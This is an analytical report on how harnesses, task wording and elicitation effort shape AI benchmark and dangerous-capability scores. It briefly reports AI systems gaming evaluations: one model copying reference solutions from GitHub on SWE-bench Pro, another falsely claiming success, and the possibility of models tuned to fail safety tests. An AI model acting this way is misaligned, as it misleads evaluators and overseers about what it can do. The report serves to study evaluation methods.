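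The benefit of summaries looks better supported. Summaries would still add about 44 points if we used the Standard harness's better FT09 run. But Lencevicius chose four games on which the published gap was already large, and R11L hardly improved under any harness, so the average benefit over all the games is probably smaller.

ARC Prize's own runs of the same model fit the idea that memory matters more as a game goes on. With the Standard harness, Gemini cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached, but 58% of those from the fourth onwards. With the Provider Adapter, the figures were 94% and 84%. This evidence is fairly weak, because a run ends at the first level the model can't clear, so the rates partly reflect where each run stopped.

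If the result for summaries holds for other models, ARC Prize could remove much of the handicap while keeping a common interface. A harness can prompt any model to summarise its history, but usually only the provider can supply the hidden reasoning.

### A person's understanding and the model's own

A harness can add a human's understanding of the task or merely stop discarding the model's own. ARC Prize's replay harness is an extreme case of the first, since people found every solution in it. OpenAI's two settings add no human understanding, because they return only the model's own observations, actions, reasoning and summaries. Treating the resulting gains as equivalent would be misleading, although both appear on a leaderboard as an effect of the harness.

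Lehmann and Vahdati point out that if an engineer has to study each failure and redesign the harness, what improves is "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand". Turning on compaction, by contrast, didn't require knowing what any of the games was about.

PRO-LONG lies between these cases. It saves every grid, action and result in a log, and the model can search the log with code. The log contains only the model's own experience, but code lets the model do things with that experience that it could not easily do by reading. Fox and colleagues measured what each part contributed by testing GPT-5.5 on the public games, with up to 500 actions per game:

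| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All the coding tools, but no log | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all the coding tools | 41.2% |

The model scored no more than 24% when it had the tools without the log, or the log with only the ability to read it. With the tools and the log together it scored 41%, so it makes little sense to attribute the gain to either one alone.

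A rival harness, which Fox and colleagues call WorldModeler, contains much more human advice than PRO-LONG. Its prompt is about 600 lines long, compared with about 30 for PRO-LONG, and instructs the model to write a Python simulator of each game and keep it up to date. WorldModeler also lets the model see images. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 in its only run, and PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% over five runs, plus or minus about 3.5 points. The extra advice may therefore have added very little.

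One reason is that the model sometimes thought of the same strategy on its own. In a game where the player controls two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG wrote its own simulator and used it to find routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% on all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. Advice to build a simulator can't help much if the model would build one anyway, though it could still help a weaker model a lot.

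PRO-LONG also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game with very different rules. Over five consecutive games, GPT-5.6's best result averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The log is therefore unlikely to work only because it suits ARC-AGI-3.

A harness can carry over to new games and still contain a lot of human knowledge about the type of game. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* explains that an earlier Tufa Labs entry used a small open model that turned each game into Python variables and explored it by running code. Competitors couldn't study the private games, so tailored systems can clearly generalise within the benchmark. But their builders knew that every game would be a grid with levels and a few possible actions. ARC Prize excludes such systems from its main leaderboard because that knowledge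 might not help on other kinds of task.

The community leaderboard accepts them. For the 25 public games, it lists scores of 5.2% for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that ARC Prize adapted for the test, and 100% for a system called Tycho. This 95-point range is weak evidence about harnesses because most of the scores are self-reported, the entries use different models, and their builders could study the games in advance.

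Models can now do some of this engineering themselves. Lehmann and Vahdati had models build 27 complete harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 without human edits, then revise each one twice after seeing how it did on five of the games. Their scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. After the revisions, average scores rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 on the other twenty. The true average gain on the twenty could plausibly be zero.

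Revising the harness separately for each game seems to work better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach scored 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3 than a method that also learned from each attempt but left the harness unchanged. In that case, a good final harness reflects what the model learned about one game, much as a person's notes would.

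### The notation Astra invented

With the Standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down. GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for this. ARC Prize gives several examples from two of the public games:

| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
| L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1… | The level, how far a part has rotated, and the lengths of the mechanisms |
| extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1 | Three changes to make, in order |
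| 9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11) | Where to click for each operation |
| Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west | The turn, and the player's position, load and direction |

In the first three notes, which come from the same game, the numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 are colours. Astra used them as names for the moving parts, so "extend8 to3" means making the colour-8 part three units long. The harness supplied only the colours of 4,096 cells. The data didn't show which cells formed an object, that the objects had lengths, or that clicking in one place would change something in another.

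This is strong evidence that the model built part of its own representation. When Webb and colleagues turned Raven-style drawings into digits for GPT-3, people separated the objects and their attributes for the model. Astra did this itself, and chose a notation in which a plan fits on one line. This resembles BACON's creation of new terms such as D³/P², except that nobody had selected the relevant columns for Astra.

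Astra could also represent a problem as programs. When ARC Prize ran it with PRO-LONG on a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes that performance to both the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

Astra may not have invented all of this during play. The public games had been available for months before Astra's release, and developers can train models on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize had seen signs of such training with its older puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each digit in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Such training could have taught Astra to look for movable parts and keep compact notes, but it is much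 less likely to have taught it the rules of the semi-private games.

ARC Prize also picked out these notes because they were striking, and a tidy note doesn't prove that the model relied on it. An evaluator could check by changing one entry, such as where to click to lengthen a part, and seeing whether Astra then clicks in the wrong place. Even if Astra relied on its notes, they didn't preserve everything it needed. It could write notes in every Standard run, but its best Standard run still scored 37 points below its best run with the Provider Adapter.

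## Software engineering benchmarks: task statements and agent harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no description of the game, so most of the evaluator's help comes through the harness. Programming benchmarks add a written task statement. In SWE-bench, the best known of them, a model receives the code of a real software project and a report of a problem that the project's developers later fixed, and it has to change the code to fix the problem. Its score depends partly on how completely the report describes what the tests will check, and partly on the harness, the software through which the model reads, edits and runs the code.

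### Missing requirements and leaked solutions

SWE-bench marks a solution by running tests that the model never sees. As Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, some of these tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing. Both sets come from the developers' original fix. A model can therefore fix the bug and still fail, because a test may call a new function by the name the developers chose, or expect the exact error message they wrote, even if the problem report mentions neither.

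Two later versions dealt with this differently. For SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, annotators removed tasks with unclear reports or unfair tests and kept 500, without changing the text a model was given for each one. SWE-bench Pro added text instead. Each of its 731 public tasks has a human-written problem statement, a list of requirements, and an interface section describing the new functions that the tests use.

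A function's name reveals little about how to write the function, so an interface section mostly clarifies how the solution will be graded. A list of requirements can help the model more, because it may describe an awkward case that a programmer would otherwise have to find in the code.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a requirement missing from the task instructions. The task was to make a program called vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. One hidden test included an application whose name fields could not be read, in a folder called Sample.app, and passed only if the program reported "Sample". The instructions were to keep names exactly as found, apart from trimming spaces, so models reported "Sample.app" or copied the error text. The developers' solution removed ".app", but the instructions did not include this step. After the researchers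 added it, all five systems they tried solved the task, which no system had solved before.

The researchers made similar repairs to the instructions of 27 tasks. Every system in the original tests had failed 18 of these, and after the repairs all the leading systems solved 15. This is close to an ablation of the task statement, since the hidden tests stayed the same. But the researchers also improved the marking software and tested a partly different set of systems after the repairs. A cleaner ablation would test one model on every task with and without the requirements and interface section.

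Task statements can also make a task too easy by giving too much detail. For a task from the email service Tutanota, the instructions named the block of code to change, so the model didn't have to find it. The repaired version describes only which error the program should report. Gorinova and colleagues cite an audit of the original SWE-bench in which the problem report contained the solution in about a third of the cases examined.

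Dan and colleagues' rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the developers achieved it. This is close to Myers's rule for olympiad problems. To check each repair, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' solution had to solve the task from the new text. Solving it shows that the text contains enough information, but the text could still give away too much. Leakage also seems hard to judge. Reviewers rejected the complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints alleged that the instructions leaked the solution.

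In all, the researchers repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, mostly for these reasons:

| Problem | Repaired | Dropped | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the text never states | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| The text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| The text gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| The tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
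| The marking software or computing environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Too low |

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. For models this strong, flawed tasks probably caused many of the failures on the old version.

Task statements matter outside programming too. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 jobs that junior investment bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Its prompts spell out industry conventions that an experienced banker might not need to be told. This is fair for testing whether a model can do the work once briefed, but the score is then little evidence of whether the model would have known the conventions. Even with this guidance, GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, failed nearly half of the marking criteria.

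### From special commands to a plain command line

In 2024, models used an ordinary command line poorly. Printing a long file could fill their context with irrelevant code, and a small mistake in an editing command could damage a file without warning. A harness called SWE-agent gave them purpose-built commands for searching a project, viewing part of a file and replacing a range of lines. It also rejected edits that broke the code's syntax. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that redesigning this interface can substantially raise SWE-bench scores without changing the model. SWE-agent's designers needed to know how programmers work and where models make mistakes, but not how to fix any particular bug.

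The later mini-SWE-agent is a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. Dan and colleagues compared it with Pi and OpenCode, two harnesses that add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. They ran three models with downloadable weights on all 642 repaired tasks. The numbers in brackets are tasks solved out of the 51 hardest:

| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
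|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the plain command line comes within a point of the best result. The main reason is probably that developers now train models heavily on this kind of work. A model that can write its own search or editing script gains little from a ready-made one.

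Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a harness to help, though. On the hardest tasks, Inkling solved 41% with Pi and 63% with OpenCode. Both harnesses have the same kinds of tools, so special tools can't explain that gap. The harness also affected token use. Kimi K3 used about 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, and its scores were nearly the same.

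### Gaps of 10 to 30 points

Other comparisons found much larger effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models on SEAL. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and the two harnesses differ in too many ways to tell which feature caused the gain.

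On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Code scored lowest of the nine harnesses that Gorinova and colleagues list running Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 58.0%, while the top harness, ForgeCode, scored 79.8%. Most of the nine came from companies competing for a place on the leaderboard, so some may be tuned to the test.

Tailoring is an even more obvious worry with SpatialBench, a set of 146 problems about analysing which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% of them with a basic harness, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with a harness from LatchBio, the company that made the benchmark.

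Claude Code is a general programming tool, so the first ten points of that gain probably didn't depend on knowledge of biology. In the basic harness, Opus stopped after an average of 2.8 steps. It passed 26% of the time when it took one step and 50% when it took six or more. The long and short runs were not on the same problems, but the pattern suggests that a fuller harness helps partly by getting the model to take more steps.

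LatchBio's further 13.6 points are harder to interpret. Its largest advantage over Claude Code was in quality control, where the score rose from 30.0% to 55.8%. These problems often depend on specialist knowledge. For some instruments, a sensible minimum number of genes per cell is between 5 and 20, but most of the models typically set it at 200. A harness whose prompt contained that fact would have done part of the task, whereas one that only told the model to check its cut-off against the data would not. Workman and colleagues describe the differences between the harnesses too generally to show which explanation is right.

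Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, which may require searching the web, reading files and running code. One harness was a single loop of reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. The last had the model write a plan, then passed the plan to a fresh conversation to carry out. These are the scores on the harder of two sets of questions, leaving out attempts that ended in a technical error:

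| | Single loop | Planner, actor and reviewer | Plan, then carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The paper's headline result is the 28-point gap for Opus between the single loop and the version with a reviewer. But the single loop also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two harnesses had identical tools, and Opus's score differed by only 2.5 points between them, while Haiku's differed by 27.5.

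Starace rejected the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness, largely because Opus had such a big gap. With the tools held constant, Haiku, the weakest Claude model, was by far the most sensitive, which fits the prediction better. However, Gemini, a much stronger model than Haiku, moved 11 points in the other direction.

A different model leads each column, but this depends on how the technical errors are counted. They affected only the Claude models and ended about a fifth of Opus's attempts with the two more structured harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, GPT-5.5 leads the middle column. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A harness that makes a model plan or check its work may partly replace that reasoning, so the effects of the harness could be smaller in normal use.

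A harness can also let a model look up the answer. Dan and colleagues audited SWE-bench Pro and found that one leading model had copied the developers' solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it had been credited with solving. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark, so access to GitHub may have raised scores more than the switch from SEAL to Claude Code did.

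### Ten points can be one per cent of the variance

In their comparison of three models and three harnesses, Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These percentages seem to conflict with the large effects mostly because they describe single outcomes, whereas a gap of ten points describes averages over many tasks.

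Each attempt scores 1 if the system solves the task and 0 if it fails. When half of all attempts succeed, every score lies 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5², or 0.25. If two harnesses, used equally often, have pass rates of 45% and 55%, each rate lies 0.05 from the average. The variance due to the harness is then 0.05², or 0.0025, which is 1% of the total. The rest is variation among attempts that use the same harness, since each harness fails on about half of its attempts.

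In general, for two harnesses whose pass rates differ by d and average p, the harness explains (d/2)² ÷ p(1 − p) of the variance. Applied to the gaps above, the formula gives:

| Comparison | Pass rates | Share of variance in single outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, SEAL and Claude Code | 45.9% and 55.4% | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.5 on SpatialBench, basic and LatchBio | 38.4% and 61.7% | 5.4% |
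| Haiku 4.5 on GAIA, the two harnesses with the same tools | 25.4% and 52.9% | 7.9% |

A harness can more than double a model's score even when the choice of harness explains less than a tenth of the variance. The share of variance explained is useful for predicting whether one attempt will succeed, but it is a poor guide to how much a leaderboard score would change with a different harness.

Zhang and colleagues measured variance in average scores instead and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ran three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. Converting their results to single outcomes makes the two studies comparable:

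| Share of variance in single outcomes | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The harness shares in the two studies differ by a factor of a little over two, while the model shares differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because of which models the researchers picked. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three that were close together on a leaderboard, whereas Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which scored about eight points below the other two. Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 would have been much lower if they had included one weaker model, and they limit their claim to models of similar ability.

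They also found that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Several of these reversals could be due to chance, because the models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart within each harness, and each score, based on 200 attempts, has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points.

### How different the harnesses were

The unit of measurement doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Averaged over the models, scores in Zhang and colleagues' grid rose by ten points from the worst harness to the best, compared with three points in Dan and colleagues' study. Scores near the ceiling explain part of this, but Zhang and colleagues' harnesses also differed more from each other. Their weakest harness never compressed the history, retried a failed tool or checked the model's work. Their strongest did all three and could return to an earlier state after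 a mistake. Dan and colleagues compared three finished coding harnesses that all worked well.

A harness seems to matter most when it supplies something the model needs and the alternative lacks. For very small models, that may be the ability to keep working. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that can run on a laptop. It scored 0.821 out of 1 with their harness and 0.271 with the best of three others. In 53 of the 54 runs with the other harnesses, the model stopped within two minutes, although it had at least an hour and a half. The Mingbird harness checks whether the requested files exist and work, and prevents the model from finishing if they don't.

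Wang and Huang designed Mingbird for models of this size, so its advantage is unsurprising. Their ablation is more informative because its tasks were not used to design Mingbird. Switching off five of the six checks on finished work lowered the score by 0.152. Putting the same advice in the prompt did not restore the score, which suggests that small models need the harness to enforce the checks.

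A strong model in a working harness may gain almost nothing from a more elaborate one. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 74 SWE-bench Pro tasks with and without their system of planners, workers and reviewers. The model scored 81.1% without the system and 82.4% with it, a difference of one task.

On 53 medical conversations, however, the same harness raised Fable's average by about 20 points compared with answering directly. Five conversations accounted for 13 of those points, and the median change was slightly negative, so the harness improved a few very bad answers but not the typical one. It also cost about seven times as much.

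An average can also hide effects that cancel out. GLM-5.3's scores with mini-SWE-agent and Pi differed by less than a point, but it solved 15 tasks only with mini-SWE-agent and 21 only with Pi. Some of these results would have changed on a second attempt with the same harness. Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task, so they can't separate luck from cases where a harness suited a particular task. Both are part of the 65% of the variance that task, model and harness leave unexplained.

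### Should a score name its harness?

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks can't be used to compare models validly unless the evaluator discloses the harness. They want each score to come with a "harness card" that lists the tools, how old history is handled, the retry rules and the output checks. They also say that, to support a claim about models, an evaluator should either use one harness throughout or test at least two models with at least two harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the coding-tools company Tessl, want leaderboards to require entries to report the harness version and at least one ablation of something other than the model.

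If the harness isn't named, a reader who saw Opus 4.5 at 45.9% in one place and a newer model at 55.4% in another could easily credit the new model with a gain that Claude Code can produce by itself. Naming the harness takes almost no effort, but it may not be enough, because settings matter too. Mini-SWE-agent, for instance, stops any command after 30 seconds by default. Dan and colleagues therefore report scores for a "system", meaning a model, a harness and a reasoning setting together.

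Requiring every entry to use the same harness removes one difference between them but doesn't make the test neutral, since a fixed harness suits some models better than others. On GAIA, planning first and then carrying out the plan gave Gemini its best score and Haiku its worst. Gorinova and colleagues add that developers may have trained a model to use tools in a particular way. An unfamiliar harness would then handicap that model for reasons unrelated to how well it programs. Zhang and colleagues accept model rankings from a common harness as valid, but only for that harness.

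Letting each company choose its own harness avoids this handicap, but a company could then try twenty harnesses and publish the best result, fully disclosing the harness it used. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. An evaluator could limit the number of attempts, or publish results at several levels of help from the harness.

People choosing a product will use the model and harness together, so they may not care how much each contributes to the score. The whole system's score is the right one for them, provided they can buy that system. But someone deciding which model to build on needs to know whether its lead would hold in a different harness.

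### Harnesses that models build

Models can build harnesses for both ARC-AGI-3 and programming. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models six hours to build a coding harness from scratch, with only Python's standard library and no internet access. Each model could use up to five million tokens to test its design with other models. The researchers then ran each finished harness on three tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics chips and two that involved fixing bugs. They repeated every task with three different "drivers", their term for the models that run inside the harness.

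Claude Opus 5.5 built the best harness. It averaged 0.468, compared with 0.438 for Claude Code on the same tasks with the same drivers. But this lead depends on one bug-fixing run. Opus's harness succeeded in three of the six bug-fixing runs and Claude Code in two, and each success adds 1/15, or about 0.067, to the average. With one fewer success, Opus's harness would have averaged about 0.40, below Claude Code. It also scored lower than Claude Code on the graphics-chip tasks, 0.447 to 0.507. The result is still impressive for six hours' work, since Claude Code is a mature commercial product.

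The harness a model works in seems to affect the harness it builds. The harness Kimi K3 built scored 0.421 when the model worked inside Claude Code and 0.256 when it worked inside OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better with Codex, where its harness scored 0.285, than with Claude Code, where it scored 0.076. Each score comes from a single building session, so luck could explain a good part of the differences.

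Some finished harnesses also worked well with one driver and collapsed with another:

| | GLM 5.3 as driver | MiniMax M3 as driver |
|---|---|---|
| Harness built by GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.435 | 0.072 |
| Harness built by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.094 | 0.366 |

The causes were ordinary. GPT-6.1 Sol's harness was supposed to check that the work was complete, but it accepted MiniMax's false claims of success. When GLM's request to use a tool was cut off partway, DeepSeek's harness copied the broken request back into the conversation, and the company serving GLM then rejected every later message. An evaluator who tested both harnesses only with GLM would have concluded that GPT-6.1 Sol had built a much better one than DeepSeek, while testing only with MiniMax would have led to the opposite conclusion.

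## Dangerous-capability tests: how hard the evaluator should try

When a better harness adds ten points to a model's coding score, it gets harder to tell how good the model itself is at programming. But if the test is meant to show whether someone could break into computer systems with the model, those ten points belong in the result, because attackers can use good harnesses too. Companies and governments use these dangerous-capability tests to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. The most serious error is a score that is too low because of under-elicitation, since it could lead them to release a dangerous model with too little protection.

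An evaluator can also help too much. An expert who keeps steering a model past its mistakes may get a result that the model could never reach alone, and readers may conclude that the model can act without people.

### A lower bound on what a model can do

A single success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with another prompt or harness. The most dangerous behaviour an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving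 after the test.

Evaluators also write about finding the "upper bound" of a model's capabilities, meaning the best the model can do with plenty of resources and no irrelevant obstacles. The score they get is a lower bound on that level.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends long, realistic tasks for this purpose. People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. The researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where to find some credentials. Writing the app cost $25 of the $1,000 total, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.

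It is hard to say how much that intervention matters. Keeping track of credentials is part of publishing an app, so by a strict standard the agent didn't finish the job alone. But an agent that needs one reminder may not be far from needing none, which is useful to know for early warning. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to document every intervention, since a headline result can otherwise overstate the agent's autonomy. They add that one success under good conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

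### Which failures should an evaluator fix?

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for this kind of elicitation. It gave three reasons for testing a model with improvements rather than unmodified. Someone might steal the model or train it further. If the model is widely available, many users will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, which is harder to hide if the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

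The evaluator first improves the prompt, tools and harness on a set of practice tasks, then runs the model on separate test tasks. METR's advice on the remaining failures depends on their cause:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
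| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |

Whether the evaluator reruns refused tasks or counts them as successes can change the score substantially. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds 40 times, refuses 20 times and makes real mistakes in the other 40. The raw score is 40%. Counting every refusal as a success gives 60%. If the evaluator stops the model from refusing and reruns those 20 tasks, and they are about as hard as the others, the model should solve half of them, for a score of 50%. The 60% figure is cautious for a safety decision but probably overestimates what the model can do.

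METR's test for a spurious failure resembles asking what the evaluator had to know about the chessboard problem to help someone solve it. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the failure, and the same correction should work on nearly all tasks. Telling the model today's date or how its tools work therefore counts as fixing a spurious failure. METR counts a failure as real if the model lacked a hint that applies only to that task.

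A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluator has fitted the harness to the practice tasks. METR also tells evaluators to look for memorised solutions, which would make the score too high. But if excluding or repeating runs lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar later practice. METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. It then checks whether the model cheated in any run and whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

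*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a checklist for experiments on elicitation itself. It tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material from leaking into development, and report techniques that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them. Elicitation techniques include better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another.

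AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. A person with little technical skill might use a plain prompt, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model and have specialists judge the results. Separate results for each kind of attacker seem more useful than a single "maximum" score, because a government might respond differently to a danger anyone could cause than to one that requires a team of experts.

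### Would a commercial harness have changed METR's results?

METR mostly uses its own harnesses, which could lead it to underestimate models if commercial harnesses are much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) checked this by comparing the two kinds of harness on METR's time-horizon test. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

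Claude Opus 4.5 used either Claude Code or ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 used either OpenAI's Codex or Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR then resampled its results at random many times to see how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

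This looks inconsistent with SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Code scored 9.5 points higher than the standard SEAL harness with the same Opus 4.5, but the two comparisons used different tasks and different alternative harnesses. Preliminary results suggested that, of METR's two harnesses, ReAct worked better for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. METR was therefore comparing the commercial products with good alternatives, which is the right way to check whether its published figures are too low.

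Claude Code and Codex are also meant mainly for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work when there was no user to reply, and Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed its original plan even after the plan proved poor. METR thought that small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, might have raised their scores moderately. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code made hardly any difference.

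The result is reassuring about those two models on those tasks. It can't rule out under-elicitation in general, since two harnesses can give the same score and both score well below the best possible harness.

### How much improvement to allow for

Even a well-elicited score may soon be out of date, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much these post-training enhancements add. They used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is C′ ÷ C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that performs as well without the enhancement.

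For example, Toolformer was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training.

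A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model 20 times better in general. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. The estimates also came from papers by other researchers, who mostly publish techniques that work, so a typical attempt probably achieves less. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any individual figure and did not know how far the gains from different techniques would add up.

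METR (2024) then measured some of these gains directly, using versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With the same simple harness, the success rate rose from 5% for the raw model to 30% for the version OpenAI had trained further by June 2023. METR's own improvements included more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. They raised the rate only to 38%, a gain that wasn't statistically significant.

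So most of the improvement came from the developer's own training, at least on these tasks. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the first gain. METR also lacked full access to the model, so someone who stole the weights might have improved its performance more. Two public harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, which shows how easily an evaluator can get a low score by accident.

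Developers have since built many of the techniques in the 2023 survey into their products. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use are now standard, so evaluators gain less by adding them. But some changes still produce large gains. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, tripled after OpenAI changed how the harness kept its history.

Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, with safeguards starting at a capability level somewhat below the one considered dangerous. METR's experiments were a first attempt to work out how large this buffer should be. The buffer would need to be larger for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can train the model further and its release can't be undone. OpenAI took a more direct approach with its gpt-oss models. Before releasing the weights, it trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and then tested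 them, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains.

### Effort, attempts and tools in 2026

Developers now disclose some of these choices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company tests dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It tests behavior in ordinary use, such as how the model handles mental health, at the lowest settings because most people use those.

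Maximum effort doesn't always give the best score, though. According to a June 2026 correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum. An evaluator who wants an upper bound may have to try several settings.

Evaluators should be just as careful about the number of attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* counts tasks that the model solved at least once, including 19 of 197 in its largest set. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would solve about 18% of tasks at least once in ten attempts. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether the model rarely succeeds at the tasks it solved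 or nearly always does.

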